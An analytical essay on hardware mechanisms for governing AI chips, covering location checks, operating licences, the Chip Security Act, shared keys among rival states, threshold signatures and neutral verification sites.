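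A smuggler could also extract the chip's private key and use it to answer from Singapore while the chip runs elsewhere. If the smuggler instead kept the chip offline, somebody would have to decide how many missed replies justify an inspection.

This gives the supplier fairly little discretion. It can choose how often to check and whom to question afterwards, but a chip that fails the test keeps running. But the supplier learns how many chips a buyer has and roughly where they are, which a military customer might consider a serious concession.

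### Region locking

With region locking, the chip instead sends the random number, a landmark server signs it, and the chip measures the delay. The chip's firmware contains the public keys of approved landmarks and a maximum delay, and the chip runs at full capacity only if a valid reply arrives in time. A smuggled chip would stop or slow down even if nobody noticed it was missing.

The designer now has to protect the chip's clock and the landmark's key as well as the identity key. An owner who slows the clock can make a distant landmark look close, and someone who steals a landmark's key can set up a false landmark beside the smuggled chips. The landmark also has to be near the buyer, perhaps on the buyer's own territory, so the host state can reach part of the supplier's enforcement system.

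As Petrie and colleagues observed, whoever runs the landmark can disable chips by not answering. If chips identify themselves when they send the number, the operator can refuse one company and still serve its neighbour. If the requests are anonymous, the operator can't cut off one buyer without cutting off every other chip in range. The supplier could also change the list of approved landmarks in a firmware update, so anonymity limits the landmark's operator more than it limits the holder of the signing key.

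### Device-specific operating licences

An operating licence that names a single device gives the supplier the most discretion. The issuer can renew one buyer's licences and refuse another's, shorten the licence period when relations worsen, or permit only reduced performance. It may require a location check before issuing a licence, but it could also use the same mechanism to demand payment, a list of users or a change in the buyer's foreign policy.

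The length of the licence largely determines how much power the issuer has over the buyer. With a 30-day licence, a buyer who falls out with the issuer has a month at most before the chips stop. A one-year licence gives the buyer time to negotiate or find other hardware, but it also gives a smuggler up to a year of use. Short licences also make an outage at the issuer's server more dangerous.

A chip's location is also a poor guide to who is using it. A company in China can rent time on chips that are where their export licence says they should be, and neither a timed signal nor a region lock would detect this. Only licence conditions on users, or some monitoring of customers by the data centre's operator, would address the problem.

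### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have so far focused on locating chips. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026.

Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, lists three broad ways to satisfy the requirement, which are inspections of facilities, attestations by companies and location signals. An attestation here is a company's legal declaration, which is much weaker evidence than a cryptographic statement signed by a chip. The signal option is the toughest and would require a chip to report its location when it comes online. The Commerce Department would choose among the options. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security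 Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's definition, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures and includes periodic audits at the buyer's site. An exporter might therefore comply without any new function in the chip.

The drafts became looser over time. In August 2025, a version in the US House of Representatives (2025) required a mechanism that "permits location verification". The committee's text of March 2026 requires reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, who has no legal training, compared the two and found that the committee's text also sets longer deadlines than the original bill.

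| Duty | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting tampering and possible diversion | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if it finds them appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

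On the slowest schedule, stronger mechanisms would arrive about four years after enactment. Rehman assumes industry pressure caused the delays, and names the Semiconductor Industry Association. That may be right, but the August 2025 draft already included the one-year deadline for the basic mechanism, seven months before the association publicly opposed the bill.

Rehman's better criticism is of the "periodic" audits in the committee's text, because an owner who knows when the auditors will come can move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors combine scheduled visits with unannounced ones for this reason. Rehman also wants Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which the text permits but does not require. That record could later help verify a treaty.

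The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that under the committee's version, the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The office expects the bureau to refuse more export licences, but very few additional people to face penalties. Ten employees could hardly investigate every chip that misses a signal, so exporters and their customers would presumably do most of the checking.

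None of the duties Rehman quotes would make a chip stop working. If the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the exporter has to tell the government, which can investigate, prosecute or refuse the next shipment. However, the stronger mechanisms are open-ended, and a later Commerce Secretary might try to include some way of disabling chips.

Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately accepted that the signal option is feasible, which its industry association doubted in public, so the dispute over feasibility is now partly about Nvidia's candour. His account is plausible, although it relies on his memory of unrecorded conversations and he is a legislator with a bill to promote. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. But a smuggler, unlike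 a customer who chose to install such a tool, would try to defeat it. Nvidia would not elaborate when Reuters asked whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. The bill would extend American policy from locating chips to controlling whether they can run.

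### The defence bill of December 2026

The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers tried to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The chip bills gained support after revelations about a relationship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the momentum to bipartisan criticism of Huang and doubts about whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export law. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The affair is also a reminder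 to buyers that a foreign service may try to reach staff and executives at a company that holds a signing key.

House Republicans released the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026) on 8 December. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the bill is more than 4,000 pages long and the House could vote on it that same week. It includes "new requirements for businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling". The article does not specify whether Commerce would still choose among audits, declarations and signals, or what deadlines apply.

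The other chip provisions restrict sales, or access to the chips afterwards. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. The licences would cover remote use, which location checks miss. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), quotes a provision capping shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the volume going to users in the United States. Commerce would also have to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies based in countries of concern, which include China, Russia and Iran. Neither report describes any power to switch off a chip already exported.

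### Beijing's response

China reacted to the idea of tracking exported chips well before Congress had passed any legislation on it. At the end of July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and American experts' claims that tracking and remote shutdown were mature technologies. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued publicly against kill switches.

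The regulator treated location and shutdown as one threat, although the bill then before Congress was mainly about location. This is understandable from a buyer's side, because a signed update could add a shutdown function to a chip built to report its location, and the buyer has limited means of checking.

In the following weeks, Chinese authorities reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September 2025 they reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. The security complaint was plausible, but Beijing also wanted customers for its own chipmakers, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

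By July 2026, as Senate leaders prepared to add the three bills to the defence bill, China's public complaint was about trade. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, who accused the United States of politicising and weaponising trade and technology and of blocking Chinese companies. The bills would have tightened the rules while the Trump administration was loosening some of them, for instance by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China.

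### Running the building in the Gulf

A supplier country can also keep control by having its own companies run the data centre, which needs no new function in the chip. The operator's staff decide which customers get access, watch what leaves the building and carry out repairs, and they can see if a rack is missing.

The United States took this approach with the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology company, was to build it, and American companies were to operate its data centres. OpenAI and Oracle were to operate the first large cluster, Stargate UAE, planned at one gigawatt. In Saudi Arabia the central company is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025. Humain planned its own data centres and joint projects with American companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department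 authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

These arrangements divide the powers differently. At Stargate UAE, as announced, the Emirati side builds and the American side operates. When G42 or Humain buys chips itself, the buyer owns the hardware, and American control depends on the conditions of the export licence. The 2025 announcements were much clearer about who builds and operates the sites than about who guards the gates or whether American officials may enter without notice, and those last two details decide who has custody. Even if an American operator controls every password in the building, Emirati or Saudi law applies there, and the host state issues the visas and commands the nearest police.

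The operator's strongest sanction is to withdraw its staff and online services. Whoever took over could still use the chips after regaining access to the software, unless the chips also needed licences. To prevent this, the supplier also needs the cryptographic controls. A host that has accepted foreign operators might object to these controls much more strongly than it did to the operators.

### Would buyers turn to other suppliers?

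Critics usually object that such controls will drive customers away from American chips. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urged lawmakers to keep the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. If customers did move to Chinese hardware, the United States would lose both the revenue and the control.

China is the obvious example, but it supports the objection only weakly. Its government discouraged purchases of American chips after the tracking proposals, but it had also spent years trying to build a domestic industry, and American export bans had already cut it off from the best products. All three pressures steer China away from American chips, so its behaviour can't show how much a location check alone would matter. The smuggling that the Chip Security Act is meant to stop suggests that many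 Chinese users still want American chips badly enough to break the law for them.

The Gulf states are a better test because they had money to spend and a choice of partners. They accepted American operators and reporting conditions in return for large shipments. This suggests that buyers will tolerate a good deal of supervision as long as the American product is clearly better and the alternative is a smaller or slower supply. But they accepted it for particular projects, and none of the announced terms put every chip under a licence that Washington could decline to renew.

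The objection is therefore weak against location checks and much stronger against operating licences. An honest buyer loses some privacy to a tracker, but a licence makes the buyer's whole AI industry depend on another government's goodwill. A prudent state would give up something to avoid that, for instance by buying part of its capacity elsewhere even at a lower quality. The supplier's leverage would then shrink as the alternatives improved, and fastest among the states most likely to quarrel with Washington.

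## The case for sharing the keys among rival states

China is unlikely to sign a treaty that lets only the United States stop the other side's chips. Under the third position, each state holds a key that the others need, so nobody can license chips, change the rules on them or open a finished model without a rival's consent.

The fear behind this position has a nuclear precedent. When the United States considered helping Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal, the Pakistani government worried that the American technology might also let Washington block the use of the weapons. Harack and colleagues, who recount the case, write that no approach available at the time could resolve this doubt. Joint keys for AI chips would give each side the same power over the other, though they would not remove this kind of doubt.

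*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) outlined an early form of shared keys, in which several parties would have digital votes and vetoes over the riskiest training runs. It called the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. Its precedent was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until several authorised people act together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also compares joint control over the start of a frontier training run to distributing a veto. The people who unlock a nuclear weapon all serve one government, but rival states would need a lock that still works when one of the key holders wants it to fail.

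### Each side licenses the other's chips

In the simplest version, China issues the operating licences for American chips and the United States issues them for Chinese chips. Each state keeps its own buildings, staff and data, but its chips stop working if the other state stops signing their licences.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a chip could enforce this. Designers would scatter thousands of small security blocks among the circuits that do the calculations. Each block switches off the logic around it unless it has recently received authorisation, and one faulty area is enough to spoil the whole computation. To renew its authorisation, a block generates a nonce, a single-use random number. The owner passes the nonce to the authoriser, who signs a licence that works only for that nonce. Ansari reports that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks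 would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. In a mutual scheme between the US and China, each country's chips would contain the other country's public key.

Harack and colleagues would also make the chip answer a cryptographic challenge at each renewal, so that an owner cannot request licences early and stockpile them. A late request could prompt an inspection, since it might mean someone has tampered with the chip. Military chips with no outside connection could still take part if someone carried the licences in by hand.

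Expiry dates also need some care. If all the American licences ran out on the 1st of the month and all the Chinese ones on the 30th, China could refuse to renew on the 1st, stopping the American chips while its own ran for another four weeks. If about a thirtieth of each side's licences came up for renewal every day, a refusal would reduce both sides' capacity at the same pace.

It also matters who makes the hardware that checks the signatures. Aarne and Petrie warn against letting one bloc supply the guarantee processor for the other's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism could restrict those chips in unexpected ways. They suggest putting two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if the outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs would not collude. The extra processor might raise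 the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the device's cost. Both sides would still have to trust the casing around the part that compares the outputs, or put one bloc's casing inside the other's.

### Mutual vulnerability as a commitment

A state's promise to stay in an agreement is easier to believe if the state would lose something by leaving. If its chips depend on a rival's signature, it could lose the use of them. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence looks like a weakness at first glance, but they compare it to nuclear deterrence, where each side's vulnerability to the other's weapons is supposed to keep both from attacking.

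Aarne and Petrie see a mutual veto as a way to preserve the balance of power, and don't expect states to use it regularly. A state that was falling behind could persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology by threatening a veto. They describe the arrangement as a "less explosive" variant of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a scheme that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under that scheme, a state that seems close to dominating through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. This expectation is meant to deter it from trying. With a mutual veto, a rival could block the project by withholding a signature instead of sabotaging it.

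Refusing to sign a licence is a real improvement on sabotage. It kills nobody, the refusing state can reverse it the next day, and it doesn't require a secret attack that the other side might mistake for the start of a war. But the threat is also easier to make, and so more tempting. A government that would never bomb a data centre over a tariff dispute might well hold up some licences over one. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest here, because they are so terrible that governments rarely threaten to use them over small matters.

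In a scenario that Harack and colleagues call very hypothetical, licences would specify how fast a chip may run. Two states could then respond to each other in small, proportionate steps, for instance by cutting performance by 5% and restoring it once the dispute was over. But I suspect the option of a small cut would also make the first cut easier to order.

The state with more chips, and an economy that relies on them more, would lose more from a mutual shutdown. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a narrower promise that their AI work will not threaten other states' security, including by undermining their nuclear deterrents. States that are behind may not want to settle for that, since they could be hopelessly outmatched by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared. They have a reason to demand a veto early, while their armies and economies still give them bargaining power.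 The leader would probably agree only if it feared sabotage, or a disaster in an uncontrolled race, more than it valued its lead.

A narrower veto, covering only frontier training runs or large new deployments of existing models, might be easier to accept because a dispute would not shut down the AI services that hospitals and banks already use. But the hardware, or somebody with access to it, would have to detect a frontier training run even when an owner had split it up or disguised it.

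States could also avoid exchanging keys. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner locks its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time and cannot unlock them early. The chips can prove to the other side that the lock is in place. Neither state wants to go first, so they could take turns, each locking a small part of its chips in every round. Both would also renew their commitments well before the old ones expired, so a missing renewal would serve as a warning. Neither state could switch off the other's chips under this arrangement, but either could leave at the end of a term with all its hardware working.

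### Outputs that both sides must unlock

Rival states can jointly control what leaves a data centre instead of the chips inside. Harack and colleagues would extend the two-key lock on newly trained models to everything that crosses a site's boundary. Each side gives the gateway machine an encryption key and keeps the matching decryption key to itself. The gateway encrypts every outgoing file with one side's key and then again with the other's. Software at a facility that both sides trust checks the files before the Verifier hands over its decryption key.

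The Verifier should use a new key for each model, since a key it has handed over can decrypt every file encrypted with it. Once the Prover has its copy of the model, it can then destroy its own decryption key, which makes any stray encrypted copies permanently useless.

With this arrangement, preventing every copy matters less, because a thief who gets an encrypted file out of the building still needs both decryption keys. The parties could add a second pair of locks at each pod's gateway, so that a thief would need four keys. Alternatively, they could give another key to a neutral party.

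The Verifier has less power than it would with operating licences; it can delay one model while the rest of the data centre keeps working. Harack and colleagues regard the delay as useful pressure, because a Prover that has spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to resolve doubts about it quickly.

The scheme suits training better than everyday use. Users have to read a chatbot's answers, so a site that serves them can't double-lock all its output. Its hardware would have to distinguish answers from pieces of the model, and an owner could try to disguise pieces of the model as answers. Someone could also reconstruct much of a model's behaviour from many of its answers. The gateway protects only what passes through it, so both sides still have to make sure the building has no hidden way out.

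### How many signatures should be enough

When more than two states hold keys, somebody has to decide how many of them must sign. If any *k* of *n* key holders can act, blocking an action takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, because *n* − *k* refusals still leave *k* holders who can sign. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. This error would matter in a negotiation, because a state that bargained for two votes under a 3-of-5 rule would wrongly think it had a veto, when blocking takes three.

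For five parties, the main choices compare as follows:

| Rule | Refusals needed to block | Lost keys it can survive | Parties that can act without the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 0 | 5 (nobody is left out) |

A 5-of-5 rule gives the best protection against a hostile coalition, because nothing happens unless all five key holders agree. Harack and colleagues point out that every key holder then has a veto, and that every site that stores a key becomes a security liability for the Prover. If the Prover needs all five signatures for a licence, an enemy can stop all future licences by destroying one key.

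Ordinary delays would also cause trouble. A chip only counts valid signatures, so a lost key or a slow official has the same effect as a deliberate refusal. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories as an open question for joint control of training runs. If each of five parties independently fails to answer one time in ten, all five will answer 59% of the time and at least three will answer 99% of the time. In a crisis the failures would not be independent, because allies would probably refuse together.

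A 3-of-5 rule still works if two keys are missing, but it lets any three parties act against the other two, so the choice of parties matters more than the threshold. If the five were the United States, Britain, Japan, China and Russia, the three allies could act without China or Russia. China would presumably insist on a rule that required its own signature, America's and one from any of the other three. Such a rule is easy to implement with cryptography, but it would restore the American and Chinese vetoes, which are the two most dangerous.

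The right threshold also depends on what the signature is for. Withholding a licence stops a chip, while withholding approval for a rule change leaves the old rule in place. A state that fears its rivals should therefore want licences to need few signatures and rule changes to need many. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused.

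This protects owners well, but it does little to restrain the major states, since each could sign licences for its own chips even if the others objected. For licences to bind a major state, the threshold *k* must exceed the number of signatures that the state and its reliable friends can supply. Its rivals can then stop its chips by refusing to sign. No choice of *k* avoids this, because rivals who can withhold licences to enforce an agreement can also withhold them for some other reason.

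### Splitting one key or counting several signatures

One of the two common ways to build a k-of-n rule is secret sharing, which splits a single key into pieces. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Let the secret be 5, and let any two of three parties be able to recover it. Somebody picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing each result by 11 and keeping the remainder. The parties receive the values of the line at 1, 2 and 3:

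- *f*(1) = 8
- *f*(2) = 11, which leaves 0
- *f*(3) = 14, which leaves 3

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover the secret. The holders of the shares 8 and 0 see a change of −8 in one step, which is 3 modulo 11. They go back one step from 8 by subtracting 3 and get the secret, 5. The holders of 0 and 3 also find a slope of 3, and they go back two steps from 0 to get −6, which is 5 modulo 11. The holders of 8 and 3 see a change of −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so they also find a slope of 3 and a secret of 5.

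One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because someone with only the share 8 can draw a line to it from every possible secret between 0 and 10, and each secret is equally likely. A 3-of-5 version replaces the line with a curve that takes three points to determine. Real keys use numbers with dozens of digits.

With secret sharing, whoever splits the key into shares knows the whole key, and any computer that later combines the shares holds a full copy. A state that controlled that computer could keep the key and would no longer need the other states' shares. More elaborate methods let the parties jointly create a key and sign with it without assembling it, but the software is harder to check.

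The other way is to collect separate signatures. Each state creates its own private key and never shares it. The chip stores all the public keys, checks each signature and counts the valid ones. There is never one complete key to steal, and the signatures show which states agreed. But because every chip stores the public keys, replacing a state's key means updating every chip. With secret sharing, the parties can issue new shares without updating the chips.

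For licences and rule changes between rivals, separate signatures seem clearly better. Encrypted data needs a different method because a file has no way to check how many parties have signed. The parties can encrypt it in layers, one for each party, as the gateway does, but then all of them have to help decrypt it. If three out of five should be enough, they need some form of secret sharing.

### How rivals would agree on new rules

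For updates to a flexHEG's rules, Aarne and Petrie propose a small group of Approvers, probably major states or blocs, whose public keys go into each guarantee processor during assembly:

- All the Approvers have to sign any new update.
- Each update has an expiry date, perhaps three months away, after which the device locks unless its owner has installed a newer one.
- A smaller number of Approvers, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current update if the group can't agree on the next one.

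The unanimity rule is meant to prevent collusion. Without it, a majority could write a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one state, or threaten to do so until a leading developer shared its technology. But unanimity also means that the rules can only be as strict as the least worried Approver will accept. Each additional Approver makes an objection more likely and agreement slower, which is a problem when the technology is changing quickly. Smaller states might share one seat as a bloc to limit the number of Approvers.

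Voting by supermajority would be faster, and Aarne and Petrie can imagine even a few multinational companies bargaining for votes. States might agree to supermajority voting if they could not predict who would be in the minority. The United States and China probably can predict this, or think they can, so each would demand enough votes to block changes alone, which would in effect make each an Approver.

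Updates expire because an owner could otherwise ignore a stricter rule by keeping the old firmware. The alternative is to have owners prove which version they run and punish those who fall behind, but this leaves two loopholes. If a chip can go back to an earlier version, a state can install the new rules, prove it, then quietly return to the old ones. If the chip can't go back, a state can delay the update until its rivals have installed theirs, and for a while only it will be able to do what the new rules forbid. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions might expire after only a month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly.

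### Repairs that create new hazards

Requiring unanimous approval for updates that expire is dangerous. If one Approver refuses to sign and nobody can extend the old rules, every chip locks when the current update expires, so that Approver can demand almost anything for its signature. The worst case is a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could refuse all further updates, and its rivals' chips would stop while its own kept running. Even without expiry, such a state could use its veto to keep the others bound by rules it no longer followed. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make such agreements unacceptable to important states.

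Extensions are meant to prevent hostage-taking. If a single signature can extend the old rules, the chips would lock only if every Approver refused to sign. But a single Approver could then also extend the old rules secretly. Suppose five states learn of a new danger and unanimously sign a stricter update. One of them then signs an extension of the old version and installs it in a hidden data centre, where the chips cannot detect that a newer update exists.

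Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret extensions harder, but it also makes it easier to hold the system hostage by refusing to sign. If *e* of *n* Approvers can extend the rules, then *e* of them can do it secretly, and *n* − *e* + 1 can block any extension. Under majority rule, either abuse takes three conspirators if there are five Approvers and two if there are three. With three Approvers, two blocs could therefore make demands of the third.

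Remote attestation of the firmware version would help, except with chips that a state claimed to have lost in transit.

Aarne and Petrie's most promising repair is meant to prevent double signing. A new update needs every Approver's signature, so whoever signs a secret extension must also have signed the update meant to replace the old rules. Each Approver could keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that gives every signature a serial number or time stamp and would not sign two versions for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

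With this repair, if the signing device breaks or someone destroys it, the state can no longer sign, and under unanimity nobody can change the rules. A backup copy of the key outside the device would solve this, but the state could use the copy to sign twice. Petrie and Aarne allow different kinds of update to require different groups of signers, so perhaps four of the five Approvers could replace a lost key. But those four could also replace the key of an Approver who merely disagreed with them.

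Some people might welcome the veto. Aarne and Petrie note the argument that AI development should go ahead only with the consent of all the major parties, because it could endanger everyone. They think this would be more feasible if the veto applied to research chips while the chips that run finished models could always fall back on a basic set of permitted work. That would make a deadlock much less serious, but it would work only if owners couldn't use the exempt chips for research.

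### The ceremony for the internet's root key

Nobody has run a system like this for AI chips, but people from several countries have jointly guarded a key to the internet's Domain Name System since 2010. The system translates website names into numerical addresses, and a security extension adds signatures so that a forger cannot redirect visitors. The signatures all depend on one root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the key in tamper-responsive devices at two sites in the United States.

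About four times a year, ICANN's staff and a group of trusted volunteers meet at one of the sites for a scripted ceremony, which ICANN films and publishes. Each site has seven volunteers who control access to the smart cards that activate the devices. At least three of them normally have to take part, so the ceremony can go ahead with four missing, and it would take five to block it. Harack and colleagues cite the ceremony as a model for how states might manage keys at a jointly controlled site.

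The ceremony has worked well, but it relies on volunteers who travel to attend. ICANN says that during the pandemic it temporarily had to hold ceremonies with remote attendance only. It had also planned to replace the root key in 2021 but could not because the volunteers were unable to travel, according to slides from NOG.fi, the Finnish network operators' group. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the devices that held it were reaching the end of their life. It tried again in 2024. The official timetable, IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, schedules the new key to enter the root zone in January 2025 and take over on 11 October 2026, six years after preparations began.

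ICANN kept the internet's signatures valid during the pandemic with two workarounds. Several volunteers handed their physical keys to ICANN's staff, and the staff signed nine months' worth of material in one sitting instead of the usual three months' worth. Rival states could hardly accept either workaround, because giving all the keys to one organisation would end joint control, and nine months of advance licences would let an owner ignore a refusal for most of a year.

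Replacing a key is also slow because so many machines need updating. The servers that check the signatures must detect a new key for 30 days before they accept it automatically. ICANN reports that more than 95% of the servers that send it data had recognised the latest key. AI chips would pose a similar problem whenever an Approver replaced its key, and some chip owners might prefer not to update.

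The more important difference is that everyone involved in the ceremony wants it to succeed. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels of Verisign and Arends of ICANN, describes a joint project between their two organisations. If the root signatures lapsed, large parts of the internet would fail for every country, so a volunteer gains nothing by not attending, but an Approver might gain a great deal by withholding its signature at the right moment. The volunteers also approve routine material that an observer can check against a script, whereas Approvers would be arguing about what the rules should say.

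Most governments tolerate having both ceremony sites in the United States. China could not keep its key to American chips there, because American police could seize it. Each state could keep its key at home, where the other could not seize it, but then neither could watch how the other stored or used its key. To hold a ceremony that both could watch, the two states would need a site that neither controlled.

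## The case for a neutral site or an international custodian

The fourth position would place the most sensitive hardware on territory that neither rival governs, in the custody of an institution that neither controls. Harack and colleagues describe the most detailed version, a neutral data centre run by a third state or an international body, preferably in a country that is not strongly aligned with either side. The location matters as well as the operator, because a neutral United Nations agency could still keep its machines in Virginia, on US territory.

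A neutral site is meant to protect both sides' secrets while a model is checked. A proper check requires bringing the Prover's model and records together with the Verifier's tests, which are sensitive because a Prover who had seen them could train a model to pass. The tests are at greater risk if the check happens on the Prover's territory, and the model is at greater risk if it happens on the Verifier's. These risks aren't always equal. For example, the Prover has much more to lose when a military model has to meet fairly generic rules.

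### How a check would work

The scheme uses two data centres. The Prover does its ordinary work in one of them, on its own territory. The neutral institution runs the other, which only does checks. Suppose the agreement forbids training a model on data about making viruses more dangerous:

1. Engineers from both sides inspect the neutral building and its machines, compare them with agreed plans, and install sensors that would reveal later changes. They also inspect the Prover's data centre.
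2. From then on, nothing enters or leaves the neutral site unless both sides agree.
3. While the Prover trains its model at home, monitoring hardware there sends the Verifier a stream of cryptographic commitments. These are hashes of the data, code and results, and they tie the Prover to one version of events without revealing it.
4. Later, the Prover sends the full records to the neutral site in encrypted form, and the Verifier sends its encrypted tests. Both sides read the program that will do the checking.
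5. The machines decrypt the records in protected memory that neither side can read. The program recalculates the hashes, confirms that they match the ones the Verifier already has, and searches the records for forbidden data.
6. Both sides receive the same result, which may be only that the training run did or did not comply.
7. The program deletes the records in a way that both sides can verify.

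In normal operation, the parties' access would be roughly as follows:

| Party | What it can see | What it can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Prover | Its own records, the hashes, the checking program and the result, but not the secret tests | The neutral site's machines, with the Verifier's agreement |
| Verifier | Its own tests, the hashes, the checking program and the result, but not the records | The neutral site's machines, with the Prover's agreement, and the Prover's own data centre during inspections |
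| Neutral institution | Who and what comes in, and files it cannot decrypt | The building's doors, power and cooling, but the machines only if both sides agree |
| Host state | Signals and internet traffic leaving the site | The roads, the border and the power supply, and the whole site if it uses force |

In Cankaya's design, by contrast, the records stay on the Prover's premises and the Verifier has to send its tests there. This seems better for the military model and the generic rules. A neutral site is more attractive when the tests are dangerous or expensive to replace, as a good set of questions about biological weapons might be.

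The scheme only works for rules that a computer can check on digital records. Harack and colleagues also warn that the scheme can't fully verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because the model could send data out or bring it in. Many AI agents now work like this, so this is a large gap for agreements about how states use AI, though it matters less for agreements about training.

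A neutral location also doesn't remove the need to trust the chipmaker. If the checks run on Nvidia's confidential computing, they depend on keys that Nvidia installed. China could inspect every wall and cable of a building in Geneva and still have to trust an American company about what happens inside the processor. The parties could instead use older, simpler chips that both can inspect, but the checks would be slower. Or they could use Cankaya's pair of machines, one trusted by each side.

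Construction could plausibly start immediately. A converted building would also work, although inspecting it thoroughly might offset some of the savings. The main technical obstacle is that nobody has publicly shown how to secure such a facility against the most capable states. Cutting it off from all networks would help, and couriers could bring in encrypted files and deliver the decryption keys separately. But the cameras and sensors also need to send data to someone outside, and it is unclear how both sides could keep monitoring a site that sends out no signals.

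### A shared workshop for testing hardware

A neutral site would also be useful for testing equipment before it goes into service. The containerised data centres that militaries might hide from their rivals would start out in this shared facility, and the network monitors used in ordinary data centres might too. The facility would have guarded doors and a controlled digital boundary, but it would be a workshop with few AI chips.

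The two sides would test devices together at the neutral site, because if they used private laboratories, whichever side had a device last could alter it. Harack and colleagues mention an alternative in which a random number generator based on radioactive decay decides who tests next, in a series with no fixed end. Neither side would know whether it was the last to hold the device, so a side that altered it would risk another test by its rival. This requires tests that are quick, cheap and good enough to find the alteration. Thorough tests of complicated electronics are usually slow, expensive and not good enough to do so, so a shared workshop is probably more practical.

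### Human assessors who can release one bit

Automated checks may miss things that a person would notice. Human assessors could fill in while better software is developed, look for mistakes in the automated results, or take over when a check flags a possible problem. However, an assessor's memory can't be wiped afterward the way a computer's can.

Harack and colleagues propose letting the assessors work inside the neutral data centre, where they would see only what the Prover had agreed to show them. For each judgement, they could send out a single bit, a yes or a no, perhaps by using a flag that both sides can see from outside the fence.

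A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but twenty answers are enough to pick out one number from about a million. A Verifier that could ask anything might therefore work out the size of a secret model by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes. The Prover would need a say in the wording and number of questions, as well as in what the assessors see.

The assessors would still know more than they had reported. One of the milder safeguards is to bar them for several years from working for any state or important AI company. At the extreme, they might have to live at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases but possible if an important agreement would otherwise collapse. Harack and colleagues suggest showing assessors the most sensitive material early in their service, so that they can do less sensitive work while that information becomes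 outdated.

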